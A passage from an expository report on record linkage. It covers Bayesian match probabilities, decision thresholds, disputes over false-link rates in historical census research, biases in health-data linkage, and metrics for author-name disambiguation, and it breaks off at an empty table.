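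A matcher also needs a prior to estimate how likely a particular link is to be right. The prior is the probability of a match before the matcher compares any details. Fellegi and Sunter could omit it only because they fixed the error rates separately for matching and non-matching pairs. Newcombe shows how to include it. If a file of a million records certainly contains the right one, a record drawn at random has about a 2⁻²⁰ chance of being it. A total weight of +24 raises the odds to 2⁴, or 16 to 1. If the right record might be missing from the file, the odds are lower.

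Newcombe also advised storing the weight with each link and noting the best doubtful candidates, since later records could settle the doubt. A system that stores only its decision can't use such evidence.

### From a prior to a probability

*De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* (Cardinal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes the Cambridge matcher, which looks for a patient from one database in another using forenames, surname, date of birth, gender and postcode. To protect privacy, each organization can replace these details with irreversible codes before sharing them. The organization also sends each name's frequency with the codes, so the matcher can give a rare name more weight without being able to read it.

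The prior for each candidate is one divided by the size of the population, whatever the size of the database. Suppose the second database covers 100,000 of a region's million people. A random resident has a 10% chance of being in it and, if so, a 1 in 100,000 chance of being any particular person there. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. This assumes that the patient is no more likely than anyone else to be in the second database, which will often make the prior too low for two hospital systems in one town.

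The matcher then adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each identifier:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log LR(name) + log LR(birth date) + …

LR stands for likelihood ratio, and the posterior odds are the odds after the comparison. The Cambridge team use natural logarithms. Their population of 852,523 gives starting log odds of −13.7, and an exact match on date of birth adds 9.3, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000.

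Partial agreement gets its own ratio. A birth date that differs only in the day, the month or the year multiplies the odds by about 0.7, so it hardly counts against a match. For names, the matcher checks whether they are identical, sound alike, share their first two letters or meet none of these conditions. Surprisingly, "James" in one record and "Jaimes" in the other is slightly stronger evidence of a match than "James" in both, because many men are called James and few people have another name that sounds like it.

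If either record lacks an item, the matcher adds nothing for it, as in the 1969 theory. That is reasonable when the gap is unrelated to whether the records match, as when a clerk skips a box on a form. It would be a mistake with news reports, where an omission can be evidence, as the missing mention of music is in the MacIsaac example.

### One match worked through

The following frequencies are invented. In a population of one million, one person in 2,000 is called David Jones and one in 200,000 is called Tobias Quennell. Two records of the same person show the same name 95% of the time and the same birth date 99.5% of the time. Two different people share a birth date one time in 20,000.

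A hospital looks for a patient called David Jones and finds a record with that name. The odds that the record is his start at 1 to 999,999. The likelihood ratio for the name is 0.95 ÷ (1/2,000) = 1,900, which brings the odds to about 0.0019, or a probability of 0.19%. The probability is low because about 500 people have the name. For Tobias Quennell, the ratio is 190,000 and the probability is 16%, because only about five people have that name.

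If the birth dates agree, the odds rise by a factor of 0.995 × 20,000 = 19,900. If they conflict, the odds fall by a factor of about 200, because a conflict occurs in 0.5% of true matches but in nearly all other pairs.

| Evidence | David Jones | Tobias Quennell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Name agrees | 0.19% | 16% |
| Name and birth date agree | 97.4% | 99.97% |
| Name agrees, birth date conflicts | 0.001% | 0.095% |

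A rare name is therefore not enough to establish a match, and a conflicting birth date outweighs the evidence from either name. The Cambridge matcher is stricter than this example and by default rules out any candidate whose birth date differs in more than one part. This saves a great deal of computing but misses the 0.033% of true matches that have such a conflict.

The same arithmetic could produce the 30% assumed earlier for Daniel Reeve. Suppose a hundred men have that name, so the odds that the convicted man is the lecturer start at 1 to 99. The convicted man was an accountant. If half of all tax lecturers have worked as accountants, compared with one man in a hundred generally, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the probability rises to 34%. The different cities count slightly against a match, and a ratio of 0.85 for them lowers the probability to 30%. These figures are much less reliable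 than a table of birth dates, but writing them down shows which guess the answer depends on.

### Where to draw the line

If p is the probability of a match, linking two records costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false match. Leaving them apart costs p × M, where M is the cost of a missed match. Linking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false match is 20 times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The 50-to-1 ratio assumed earlier for a false accusation gives 50/51, or about 98%.

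In 1968 Tepping, in *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records*, extended this reasoning to actions between linking and not linking. Benjamin Tepping, a statistician at the US Bureau of the Census, applied it to magazine publishers who had to match new orders with existing subscribers. One publisher's staff put the cost of a false match at $6.01 and of a missed match at $2.59. With only two choices, the formula would have them link above 70%. But they could also treat an order provisionally as a match, or provisionally as a new subscriber, while they looked for more information. With those options, it was cheapest to:

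- link outright above 92%;
- link provisionally and check between 64% and 92%;
- keep the records apart provisionally and check between 19% and 64%;
- keep them apart for good below 19%.

Waiting for the check to finish before acting never had the lowest loss. A language model that can search further or ask the user has similar choices, so its threshold for stating an identity outright should be higher than the two-way formula gives.

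Cardinal and colleagues also counted misidentification 20 times as heavily as a failure to link, but they set their threshold by experiment. They tried every whole number from 0 to 15 as the minimum log odds for a match. For each, they multiplied the misidentification rate by 20 and added the share of people present whom the matcher failed to find. The total was lowest at 5, which became the default. Log odds of 5 are odds of 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%. David Jones, at 97.4%, would pass the 95% threshold from the formula but fail this one.

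The formula corresponds to log odds of about 3. If the matcher's odds were accurate, a minimum near 3 should have done best, so the higher figure may mean that the odds were too high near the threshold. The scoring could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers added together two rates that are shares of different groups.

### A lead over the next candidate

The matcher's second rule can require the best candidate to beat the next one by a minimum margin. Cardinal and colleagues explain why with a population of two people called Alice and 98 called Bob. A patient called Alice has a 50% chance of being each Alice. If the matcher underestimates how common the name is by a factor of ten, it gives each of them 91%. Each figure looks convincing alone, but they cannot both be right because the two Alices are different people.

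With accurate odds, two different people could never both exceed 50%, and any higher threshold would leave at most one candidate. The lead rule therefore protects mainly against bad estimates. The Cambridge matcher has reason to expect some, since it takes name frequencies for English patients from American birth and census records. (It treats no name as rarer than one in 200,000, which limits the damage when a name is missing from the lists.)

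The researchers tested the lead, like the minimum odds, at values from 0 to 15, and 0 gave the best total. The matcher therefore requires no lead by default, and if two candidates tie, it takes whichever comes first in the file. Requiring a larger lead greatly reduced misidentification when the minimum odds were low but made little difference when they were high. If a lead is required and a database contains two identical records of one patient, the matcher will never link that patient, because neither record can lead the other.

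A required lead would probably be more useful for names in news articles, where the minimum odds would have to be lower because birth dates are rarely given. If an article fits two men called Daniel Reeve almost equally well, the sensible answer is that it could be either.

### How often the matcher was right

The researchers tested the matcher on four databases from the NHS trust that runs mental health services in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough. Together these held 756,821 people with NHS numbers. The matcher did not see the numbers, which served only to check its links. These are averages over all twelve ways of searching one database for the patients in another:

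| Minimum log odds | Minimum lead | People present whom the matcher declared present | Misidentification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0.965% |
| 5 (default) | 0 (default) | 96.5% | 0.249% |
| 15 | 15 | 73.5% | 0.083% |

At the default settings, the misidentification rate ranged from 0.123% to 0.429%, depending on the databases. The paper's methods define this rate as the share of declared matches that were for the wrong person, although one table caption describes it as a share of the people searched for. The 96.5% includes the few people who were present but whom the matcher linked to somebody else's record. The published figures imply fewer than a hundred such people among some 127,000 in the search for patients of the mental health system RiO in the much larger SystmOne.

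Most of the wrong links in that search must therefore have involved patients who had no record in SystmOne. The matcher linked them to someone similar instead. Entity linkers make the same mistake when the right person is not on their list, as with the journalist Peter Blackburn.

In the same search, lowering the threshold from 5 to 0 would have added about 2,400 links, roughly a quarter of them wrong if the error rate is a share of declared matches. The matcher gave these links probabilities between 50% and 99.3%, so treating them as doubtful was justified.

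The strictest setting, log odds of 15, means odds of more than three million to one, yet the check counted about one link in 1,200 as wrong. Some of those links may be correct. For instance, a person who changes gender can get a new NHS number, and the check would then count a correct link as an error. Even so, the matcher's highest odds can't be taken literally. Once a calculated error rate falls below the rate of mistakes in the records and assumptions behind it, further agreement between fields gives little information about the real risk.

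The paper's main measure of its odds is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was in the second database got higher odds than one who was not. This was between 0.997 and 0.999, which is excellent ranking, but the measure doesn't test calibration. Doubling every log odds would leave it unchanged while making the stated probabilities much too extreme.

The test was also easier in some ways than a typical linkage. It left out people without a valid NHS number, who may well be harder to match, and all four databases came from one trust. The researchers used the RiO and SystmOne records to estimate how often details differ, but the matcher did about as well on databases not used for those estimates.

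### Who goes unmatched

In the search from RiO to SystmOne, the odds of a correct link were 1.9 times as high for men as for women of similar age, ethnicity, diagnosis and neighbourhood, probably because women more often change their surnames when they marry. Surnames differed between the two databases for 6.8% of women and 2.2% of men. Of all the patients the matcher failed to link correctly, 65% had completely different surnames and 75% had completely different postcodes in the two databases, while 94.5% had identical birth dates.

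The published settings show how this happens. Suppose a woman has married, changed her surname and moved, and one woman in a hundred shares her first name:

| Evidence | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −13.7 |
| Birth date agrees | +9.3 |
| First name agrees | +4.6 |
| Gender agrees | +0.7 |
| Surname differs | −2.9 |
| Postcode differs | −1.2 |
| Total | −3.2 |

The total corresponds to a probability of 4%. If only one woman in 10,000 had her first name, the probability would be 81%, still well short of the default. Both probabilities may be reasonable given the available evidence. But with one threshold for everyone, the matcher abstains more often for people whose details change, so a study of the linked records would underrepresent them. Harron warns that even a little linkage error can bias research if it affects some groups more than others.

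Younger patients and patients from poorer areas were also slightly less likely to get a correct link. Black patients and patients of mixed ethnicity were more likely to get one than white patients, and patients whose ethnicity was unknown were less likely. The direction of these gaps can vary: an earlier London study that linked health and school records found that Black and Asian children were less likely to be linked than white children, after adjusting for other differences. The Cambridge analysis counted only correct links, so it does not show whether any group had more false ones.

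### When one fact counts twice

Adding up the evidence from each field is valid only if the fields are independent given whether the records match. An error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely when both records belong to one person, and a chance agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely when they belong to different people. Cardinal and colleagues give the extreme example that if everybody called Alice had the surname Smith, the surname would add no evidence once the first name had matched.

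Real records break the rule in milder ways. Most people called David are men, so once a matcher has counted the name David Jones, the fact that both records are male adds almost no evidence. Counting gender as separate evidence would double the odds and raise the probability in the earlier example from 97.4% to 98.7%. The Cambridge matcher avoids this by using the frequency of each first name among people of the same gender. It doesn't correct for names going in and out of fashion, so it gives too much weight to an old-fashioned name shared by two people born in the same year.

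Errors also tend to occur together. First names differed between RiO and SystmOne for 2.36% of patients, and surnames for 4.86%. If these differences were independent, both names would differ for about 0.11% of patients. The actual figure was 0.44%, four times as high, partly because some records had the first name and surname swapped. Marriage can also change a woman's surname and address at once. A matcher that treats these two changes as independent evidence will overestimate the probability that her records belong to different people.

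Families cause the opposite error. Suppose a man is missing from the second database, but his twin brother is in it and lives at the same postcode. Suppose also that one person in 1,000 has their surname and 50 people share the postcode. Under the published settings, the surname adds 6.9, the birth date 9.3, the postcode 9.4 and gender 0.7, while the different first name subtracts only 5.1. From a start of −13.7, the total is about 7.5, so the matcher would give a probability above 99.9% that the two brothers are one man. Requiring the best candidate to lead the next one by some margin wouldn't help, because there is no other candidate. The error arises because the calculation counts the shared surname, birth date and postcode as independent evidence, although the brothers share all three because they are twins.

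Fellegi and Sunter thought that linkage would be "quite robust against departures from independence" if the records had enough identifying information, but accepted that the weights could no longer be read as probabilities. Double-counted evidence may leave the ranking of candidates mostly intact, which is enough for a system that only has to pick the best one, but not for one that must also report how likely the match is to be correct.

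Their theory allows a remedy, since it requires independence only between groups of fields. A developer could put surname, birth date, postcode and first name in one group and measure how often each combination occurs. The twins' pattern, in which everything but the first name agrees, would then get a likelihood ratio that accounts for siblings. This needs far more data than estimating each field separately, because most combinations are rare. Web pages that copy one another also belong in a single group, however many there are.

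## The dispute over false links in US census research

The Cambridge matcher could compare full birth dates, and at its default settings only about one link in 400 was wrong. Economists who link Americans from one old census to another have only a name, an age in years and a state or country of birth. They disagree about how often they link the wrong people. One team found that 15% to 37% of the links made by widely used algorithms were false. Another tested some of the same algorithms and found error rates below 5%. The two teams get similar results when they run the same algorithms on the same records, so most of the gap comes from the records and settings each team chose.

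### Matching on name, age and birthplace

US census records, including names, become public after 72 years. By linking a person's records across censuses, economists can study, for example, whether the sons of poor men stayed poor. They usually avoid matching on details that change, such as address or occupation. Those details would help them find men who stayed in one place and one job, but men who moved would drop out of the study. Most studies also leave out women, because they usually changed their surnames when they married.

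Even details that should stay the same often differ between records. Census takers counted St. Louis twice in 1880, and *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly 46% of first names did not match exactly between the two counts. Many people also rounded their ages to a multiple of five.

Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, give a real example. Iowa's 1915 census lists Paul Coulter, aged 3, born in Kansas. The closest candidates in the 1940 census are Paul Coater, 28, and Paul Courter, 29, both born in Kansas. A person linking the records by hand chose Coater, whose age fits exactly, while an algorithm chose Courter, whose name is closer. Nobody knows whether either choice was right.

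Four methods are at the centre of the dispute:

- Joseph Ferrie's method, from 1996, leaves out common names. It compares phonetic versions of surnames and picks the candidate closest in age.
- Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson include common names if the combination of name, age and birthplace is unique. Their method looks for a candidate of exactly the right age, then one year off, then two. If two candidates fit equally well, it links neither.
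- James Feigenbaum has people link a sample by hand and then fits a statistical model that imitates their choices.
- Abramitzky, Roy Mill and Santiago Pérez build on the theory of Fellegi and Sunter. Their method estimates the probability of each match without any hand-linked examples, and comes in a strict and a lenient version.

### How many links reviewers rejected

Bailey and colleagues tried to link the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina to the 1940 census. Trained reviewers first did this by hand. Two judged each case independently, and three more settled any disagreement. They linked 45% of the boys, and comparisons with genealogists' work suggest that about 4% of these links were wrong.

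The team then ran the algorithms. Where an algorithm's links differed from the hand links, two reviewers looked at both choices and other close candidates without knowing where each came from. A link counted as false if the reviewers rejected it.

Because reviewers also make mistakes, the team built a second, simulated test with known answers. They removed 15% of the boys at random, to represent deaths, emigration and people the census missed, and added typical errors to the names and ages of the rest. A third test used Union Army veterans whom genealogists had already traced to the 1900 census.

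| Method | Boys linked | False links, birth certificates | False links, simulated records | False links, veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon names only | 28% | 25% | 27% | 23% |
| Unique name and age | 42% | 32% | 33% | 24% |
| Trained on human choices | 52% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Estimated probability, lenient | 46% | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| Estimated probability, strict | 28% | 15% | 11% | 10% |

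The false-link figures are shares of the links made, so they equal one minus precision. Changing the last method from strict to lenient added links for 18% of the boys, but fewer than a third of those links were correct.

Phonetic codes, which are meant to catch misspellings, made linking less accurate. They give "Meyer" and "Moore" the same code, which produces false matches and creates ties that hide correct ones. Middle initials were more useful. When the two records had conflicting initials, reviewers had rejected at least 87% of the links, though they had seen the initials when they decided. Dropping those links cut the second method's error rate from 32% to 26% and lost few correct links. A conflicting initial is therefore strong evidence against a match, unlike the missing "Leon" in the Battle case.

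### How false links weaken an estimate

The intergenerational income elasticity measures how far income persists between generations. Using the hand links, Bailey and colleagues estimated it at 0.24, meaning that fathers who earned 10% more than average had sons who earned about 2.4% more.

Suppose a study includes 100 sons of such fathers, but 20 of the links lead to unrelated men with average incomes. The 80 real sons earn 2.4% more than average, so the whole group earns (80 × 2.4% + 20 × 0%)/100 = 1.9% more, and the estimate falls from 0.24 to 0.19. The false links make the country look more mobile than it was.

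If the wrong men's incomes do have some connection with the fathers' incomes, the formula becomes

estimate ≈ (1 − f) × b + f × w,

where f is the share of false links, b is the elasticity among correct links and w is the elasticity among false ones. (This assumes that fathers' incomes have a similar average and spread in both groups.) One method, which linked common names and chose among tied candidates, had a false-link rate of 67% and a w of 0.05. The formula gives 0.33 × 0.24 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.11, which is what the researchers found.

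The damage from false links depends on more than their share. Ferrie's method with exact spellings had 20% false links, yet its estimate was within 0.01 of the hand-linked one. Its w was 0.15, probably because men with similar names from the same state often come from similar families. Feigenbaum's method had about 30% false links, and its estimate was also statistically indistinguishable from the hand-linked one. Confusing two men who earn similar amounts does little harm in a study of incomes, but it would matter in an answer about one of them.

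The strict method with the fewest false links gave an estimate 20% too low, partly because the boys it linked were not typical. Giving more weight to the kinds of boys it tended to miss halved the shortfall. Bailey and colleagues put the combined effect of false links and unrepresentative samples at up to 29% in the published abstract, but 20% in an author manuscript. When they removed the false links, all the methods gave estimates of about 0.23.

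### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams have a stake in the answer, because Abramitzky and his four co-authors helped devise three of the four methods, and Martha Bailey runs the project that produced the hand-linked birth certificates.

The figure of less than 5% comes from a comparison with family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, whose users attach census records to their ancestors. Abramitzky and colleagues had a laboratory at Brigham Young University link the 1910 and 1920 censuses and check the links against these trees:

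| Method | Men linked, of about 47 million | Links the trees could check | Disagreement with the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique name and age | 11 million | 3.39 million | 4.8% |
| The same, stricter | 8 million | 2.78 million | 2.9% |
| Estimated probability | 3.6 million | 1.36 million | 2.4% |

The trees are good evidence because relatives often know things that censuses don't record. But they are not fully independent of algorithms, since FamilySearch automatically suggests records to its users. They also cover fewer than 40% of the links, and only men whose relatives had found them in both censuses.

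This last restriction probably matters most. If a man died in 1915, his tree should contain no 1920 census record, so the comparison leaves him out even if an algorithm has linked him to a living namesake. In an invented example, an algorithm looks for 1,000 men, of whom 150 have died or emigrated. It links 200 of the others correctly and 10 wrongly, and it links 30 of the missing men to namesakes. A check against family trees covers only the 210 links for men who are in both censuses, and finds that 10, or 4.8%, are wrong. Across all 240 links, 40 are wrong, or 17%. Most of the Cambridge matcher's wrong links in its largest search were also for people with no record to find.

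The veterans give a fairer comparison because both teams used them. Bailey and colleagues measured false-link rates of 10% to 24%. Abramitzky and colleagues measured roughly 5% to 30%, depending on the settings, and acknowledge that the results are similar when the algorithms are the same. Their methods with false-link rates of 5% or 10% found only 10% to 30% of the veterans, while those that found 50% to 60% got 15% to 30% of their links wrong. Two people who linked the veterans by hand, using only names, birth years and birthplaces, found about 63% and got about 25% of their links wrong. The genealogists did better because they had pension files and other records, so the main limit is the available information rather than the use of a computer.

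Abramitzky and colleagues make several objections to the higher figures:

- They say that Bailey and colleagues counted a link as false whenever the reviewers had found no match for that boy. According to the published paper, however, reviewers looked again at every link that differed from theirs. A fairer complaint is that the original reviewers had instructions to reject any link they were not completely sure of. If they applied the same standard in the line-up, some correct but doubtful links would count as errors. This can't explain most of the errors, because the rates were also high in the simulated records, where no reviewer was involved.
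- They object to results that use Soundex, an old phonetic code that they consider outdated. These results are indeed worse, with up to 43% false links before ties are included, but the range of 15% to 37% does not depend on them.
- They point out that linking a sample produces more errors than linking a whole population. If a sample includes only one of two John Smiths, an algorithm can't see that the name is ambiguous. Bailey and colleagues tested this and found that using the whole population lowered one method's error rate from 25% to 20%. No method got below 15%.

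Abramitzky and colleagues also linked two separate transcriptions of the 1940 census. Between 98% and 100% of the links were correct, but the method linked only 43% to 67% of the people. This test is easier than linking two different censuses, because people can die, emigrate or give a different age between censuses.

The teams also disagree about how large an error matters. In Abramitzky and colleagues' study of fathers and sons from Iowa, the elasticity ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 depending on the method. They consider this stable because the differences are within the margin of error and would not change a study's general conclusion. But the lowest estimate is 25% below the highest, which is close to the distortion that Bailey and colleagues consider serious.

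Both teams recommend comparing results from several methods, and both found that keeping only the links on which methods agree reduces errors but shrinks the sample. On the birth certificates, requiring Ferrie's and Feigenbaum's methods to agree cut the false-link rate to 10%, and combining twelve methods cut it to 6%. On the veterans, combining five methods gave a precision of about 96%.

### Mothers and babies in England

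Modern health records can give much lower error rates, but the errors may still fall mostly on particular groups. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, tested a method that links babies' hospital records to their mothers' without using names. It compares details such as the hospital, the mother's age, the length of the pregnancy and the family doctor's practice. They checked the results for 72,817 babies born in 15 English hospitals against other records that contained NHS numbers. The method linked 72,520 babies, 636 of them (0.9%) to the wrong mother.

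Twins and other multiple births made up 2.7% of the correct links but about 20% of the false ones. Based on the published counts, about 6% of the linked babies from multiple births were matched to the wrong mother, compared with 0.7% of single babies. Very premature babies and babies with medical problems were also overrepresented among the false links, and White babies were slightly underrepresented. Missing information was a major cause. About 64% of the falsely linked babies had no recorded length of pregnancy, compared with 12% of those linked correctly.

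Stricter rules reduced the false links but introduced a different error:

| Rule | False links | Babies left unlinked | Odds of delivery complications, Black mothers relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| True links | None | None | 0.98 |
| Original threshold | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| Higher threshold | 0.3% | 10.7% | 0.89 |
| Exact agreement only | 0.1% | 51.5% | 0.80 |

With the true links, the odds of complications are practically the same for the two groups. When records are linked only on exact agreement, Black mothers appear to have 20% lower odds, and the difference is statistically significant. This false result arises because records of Black mothers and records of complicated deliveries were both harder to link. A researcher who compared linking rules only on precision would have chosen exact agreement.

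### Dengue and stillbirth in Brazil

False links are a greater danger when true matches are rare. Paixão, Harron and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, wanted to find women who had dengue during a pregnancy that ended in stillbirth. They had 678,999 records of dengue and 62,373 of stillbirths, and a careful search with manual checks found just 191 matches. They then compared the standard Brazilian linkage software, ReclinkIII, with an algorithm they wrote themselves:

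| Method | True links | False links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReclinkIII, strict | 102 | 23 | 81.6% | 53.4% |
| ReclinkIII, loose | 114 | 674 | 14.5% | 59.7% |
| Own algorithm, strict | 123 | 8 | 93.9% | 64.4% |
| Own algorithm, loose | 132 | 61 | 68.4% | 69.1% |

Loosening the threshold in ReclinkIII added 663 links, of which only 12 were correct. The software's default settings gave a common name such as Maria as much weight as a rare one. The researchers' own algorithm took the most common names into account, which probably helps explain its better results.

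Checking doubtful pairs by hand worked better than lowering the threshold. The researchers started from their own strict links, inspected the pairs just below the cut-off, and added 37 correct ones. This raised recall from 64% to 84% without adding any false links. They warn that this much manual work may be impractical for larger databases.

### How much error is acceptable

None of these four teams names a single acceptable error rate, because links that suit one study can be unsuitable for another. Paixão and colleagues wanted to compare women who certainly had dengue with others, so they accepted missing many cases to exclude false ones. They warn against using the same links to calculate how often dengue ends in stillbirth, because the missing cases would make the rate too low.

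Abramitzky and colleagues add that false links usually weaken a relationship without reversing it, so researchers who only need to know whether an effect is positive or negative can tolerate more of them than those who need to know its size. They advise choosing a method according to the research question and the amount of data. Bailey and colleagues go further and advise researchers in general to put precision ahead of sample size.

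Harron and colleagues describe a way to use two thresholds in one study. When researchers identify who has a disease by linking people to a disease register, they can count people with very strong links as cases and people without even a weak link as healthy. They exclude everyone in between, which amounts to abstaining on doubtful links.

Statisticians sometimes use a rule of thumb for the error rate in linked data. Li (2021), in slides for a New Zealand research colloquium, gives 1%, citing 1993 work by Fritz Scheuren and William Winkler. Below that rate, researchers can analyse the data as if all the links were correct. Above it, large or complicated models need to allow for the errors. The English mother-and-baby links just meet this standard, but none of the census methods that Bailey and colleagues tested do. Yet researchers also work with higher rates. Shaw, Harron and colleagues (2022),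 in *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research*, report a check on a linkage between a database of over 100 million Brazilians and tuberculosis records. At the cut-off the check identified as best, 8.9% of the links were false and 7.5% of the true matches were missing.

Britain's Office for National Statistics set much stricter limits when it matched the 2021 Census to a follow-up survey. It required a precision of at least 99.90% and a recall of at least 99.75%, and achieved 99.96% on both for individuals. Statisticians use the survey to estimate how many people the census missed, so if they fail to match someone who is in both, they count that person as missed. In a population of 60 million, failing to find 0.25% of the matches would inflate the population estimate by about 150,000.

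When ONS linked the same census to NHS records, it estimated a precision of 99.95%. That is accurate enough for most national statistics, but across 55.1 million links it implies that about 27,500 census records have somebody else's NHS number attached.

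## Author profiles in bibliographic databases

A wrong link between two census records usually assigns one man's income to another. A wrong link can do more damage in a database of scientific papers, which gathers all of an author's papers, sometimes hundreds, into a single profile. Because the links between papers form chains, one wrong link can merge all the papers of two different authors. Bibliometricians can now measure this error separately from the opposite one, splitting an author's papers across several profiles, but they disagree about which is worse. Their published error rates also depend heavily on which authors they test.

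### From signatures to profiles

D'Angelo and van Eck (2020), in *Collecting large-scale publication data at the level of individual researchers*, describe how Leiden University sorts the authors in its copy of Web of Science, which held over 50 million publications in 2017. The method has three main steps:

1. It puts all signatures with the same surname and first initial into one group. "Grosso, Andrea", "Grosso, Andrea Cesare" and "Grosso, Anna" all go into "Grosso, A".
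2. It compares every pair of papers in a group and adds up points for what they have in common.
3. It links each pair whose total exceeds a threshold. All the papers that a chain of links connects become one profile.

These are some of the points:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Same email address | 100 |
| One paper cites the other | 10 |
| Same university department | 10 |
| More than two shared co-authors | 10 |
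| One shared co-author | 4 |
| Same journal | 6 |
| Same first name, uncommon | 6 |
| Same first name, common | 3 |
| Conflicting initials | −10 |

Experts chose these values and adjusted them on test data. The values work much like the weights in record linkage, but they do not come from measured likelihood ratios, so a total of 20 points does not correspond to any particular probability. Some of the evidence also overlaps. Two namesakes in one department may well write with the same colleague and publish in the same journal, and the method then counts all three facts in favour of a match, as the hospital matcher did with the twins.

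### One wrong link

Suppose two people sign their papers "D. Reeve", one with 40 papers and the other with 60. The database compares 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of papers by different people. If it wrongly links one such pair in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 21%. This figure is rough because it treats the errors as independent, which they are not. One wrong link is enough to put all 100 papers into one profile. In that profile, 2,550 pairs of papers are by the same person and 2,400 are by different people, so its precision is 52%.

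A language model that writes a biography from web pages runs the same risk if it accepts every new page that fits at least one page it has already accepted. It would do better to check whether the new page fits all the accepted pages taken together.

Schulz, Mazloumian and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting citation networks for large-scale author name disambiguation*, build part of this check into their method for Web of Science. They score two papers as the sum of four terms:

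- 0.54 × the share of co-authors in common, relative to the shorter list;
- 0.75 if one paper cites the other;
- 0.19 × the number of references in common;
- 1.02 × the share of citing papers in common, relative to the less cited paper.

A score above 1 links two papers. Six shared references are enough (1.14), but a citation from one paper to the other is not. The links produce small clusters, and a second step merges two clusters only if the average score across all their pairs exceeds 0.011, counting pairs that score below 0.19 as zero. To merge the two Reeves in this step, the scores of their 2,400 pairs would have to total more than 26 (2,400 × 0.011), which is more than one stray pair can contribute. But a cluster of two papers needs a total of only 0.66 to join a cluster of 30, so people with few papers are much less protected from wrong merges. The first step also still joins papers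 through chains of links.

In two large test collections, *GRAND-HC* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that for nearly 40% of ambiguous names, one person had written more than half of the papers. Systems trained on such data mostly learn to recognize the prolific author and tend to merge the others, which is another disadvantage for authors with few papers. In one collection, an average of 62 people shared a name, but two common ways of estimating that number gave averages of 27 and 46.

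### Measuring merged and split profiles

Pairwise precision and recall, as defined earlier for record pairs, also work for pairs of papers. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of papers, so a few prolific authors can dominate the result. The B-cubed measures give each paper equal weight instead. If P(i) is the profile that contains paper i, T(i) is the set of papers by its real author, and N is the number of papers, then

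B-cubed precision = (1/N) Σ |P(i) ∩ T(i)| / |P(i)|

B-cubed recall = (1/N) Σ |P(i) ∩ T(i)| / |T(i)|

Precision here is the average share of a paper's profile that belongs to its author. Recall is the average share of the author's work that the profile contains.

Cappelli and colleagues add two measures that count people and profiles rather than papers. If a profile contains papers by g different authors, and an author's papers lie in p different profiles, then

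lumping error = the average of (g − 1)/g over all profiles

splitting error = the average of (p − 1)/p over all authors

Their example has six authors with the same name. Author A wrote ten papers and author B three. In one outcome, a system puts five of A's papers into a profile with B's three. For these two authors alone, and if A's other five papers had a profile to themselves, the measures would be:

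| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 23 / (23 + 15) | 0.61 |
| Pairwise recall | 23 / (23 + 25) | 0.48 |
| B-cubed precision | (5 × 5/8 + 3 × 3/8 + 5 × 1) / 13 | 0.71 |
| B-cubed recall | (10 × 1/2 + 3 × 1) / 13 | 0.62 |
| Lumping error | (1/2 + 0) / 2 | 0.25 |
| Splitting error | (1/2 + 0) / 2 | 0.25 |

The 15 false pairs come from joining five papers by A to three by B, and the 25 missing pairs come from splitting A's papers into two halves.

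Cappelli and colleagues compare three outcomes for all six authors. F1 combines precision and recall, as before, and the structural score is 1 minus the average of the lumping and splitting errors.

| Outcome | Pairwise F1 | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | Lumping error | Splitting error | Structural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only splits | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
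| Only merges | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Some of each | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The second row implies two profiles, one with five authors and one with a single author, since (4/5 + 0)/2 = 0.40. The third row implies four profiles with two, four, one and one authors, since (1/2 + 3/4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.31. Two of the six authors are each split evenly between two profiles, which gives (1/2 + 1/2)/6 = 0.17.

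One system merges five people into one profile, while the other both merges and splits people. The F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.46 don't show this difference. The five-person merger gets a better structural score than the mixed outcome, although a typical paper in the merged case is in a profile where 71% of the work is by other people.

### Which error is worse

Cappelli and colleagues argue that precision should come first because a merged profile credits people with work they did not do, and this is hard to undo once other systems have copied it. A split profile is easier to repair because citations, co-authors or a registered identifier may later show that the pieces belong together. They therefore choose between systems on B-cubed precision first, then lumping error, then a composite score. They accept that historians, who may care more about finding everything a person wrote, could reverse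 the order.

Their structural score does not follow this principle, as they acknowledge, because it weights both errors equally. In a made-up test with 12 authors and 35 papers, one system only split authors and another only merged them. The splitter had perfect B-cubed precision and the merger 0.83, yet the merger got the better structural score (0.96 against 0.93). The composite score, in which the structural score counts for 20%, put the splitter ahead by 0.023, but the merger would win if the structural score counted for 60%.

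The lumping error also has weaknesses. It counts authors rather than papers, so one stray paper in a profile of 100 raises it as much as merging two authors with 50 papers each. And because it is an average over profiles, a system can lower it by producing many tiny correct profiles.

This seems to have happened in an experiment by the same team. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *OC-AND*, took a standard test collection and replaced its metadata with what the open database OpenCitations holds for the same papers. The original had abstracts for 78% of papers and affiliations for 73%, while the open version had neither. They ran one disambiguation system, BOND, on both:

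| | Original metadata | Open metadata |
|---|---|---|
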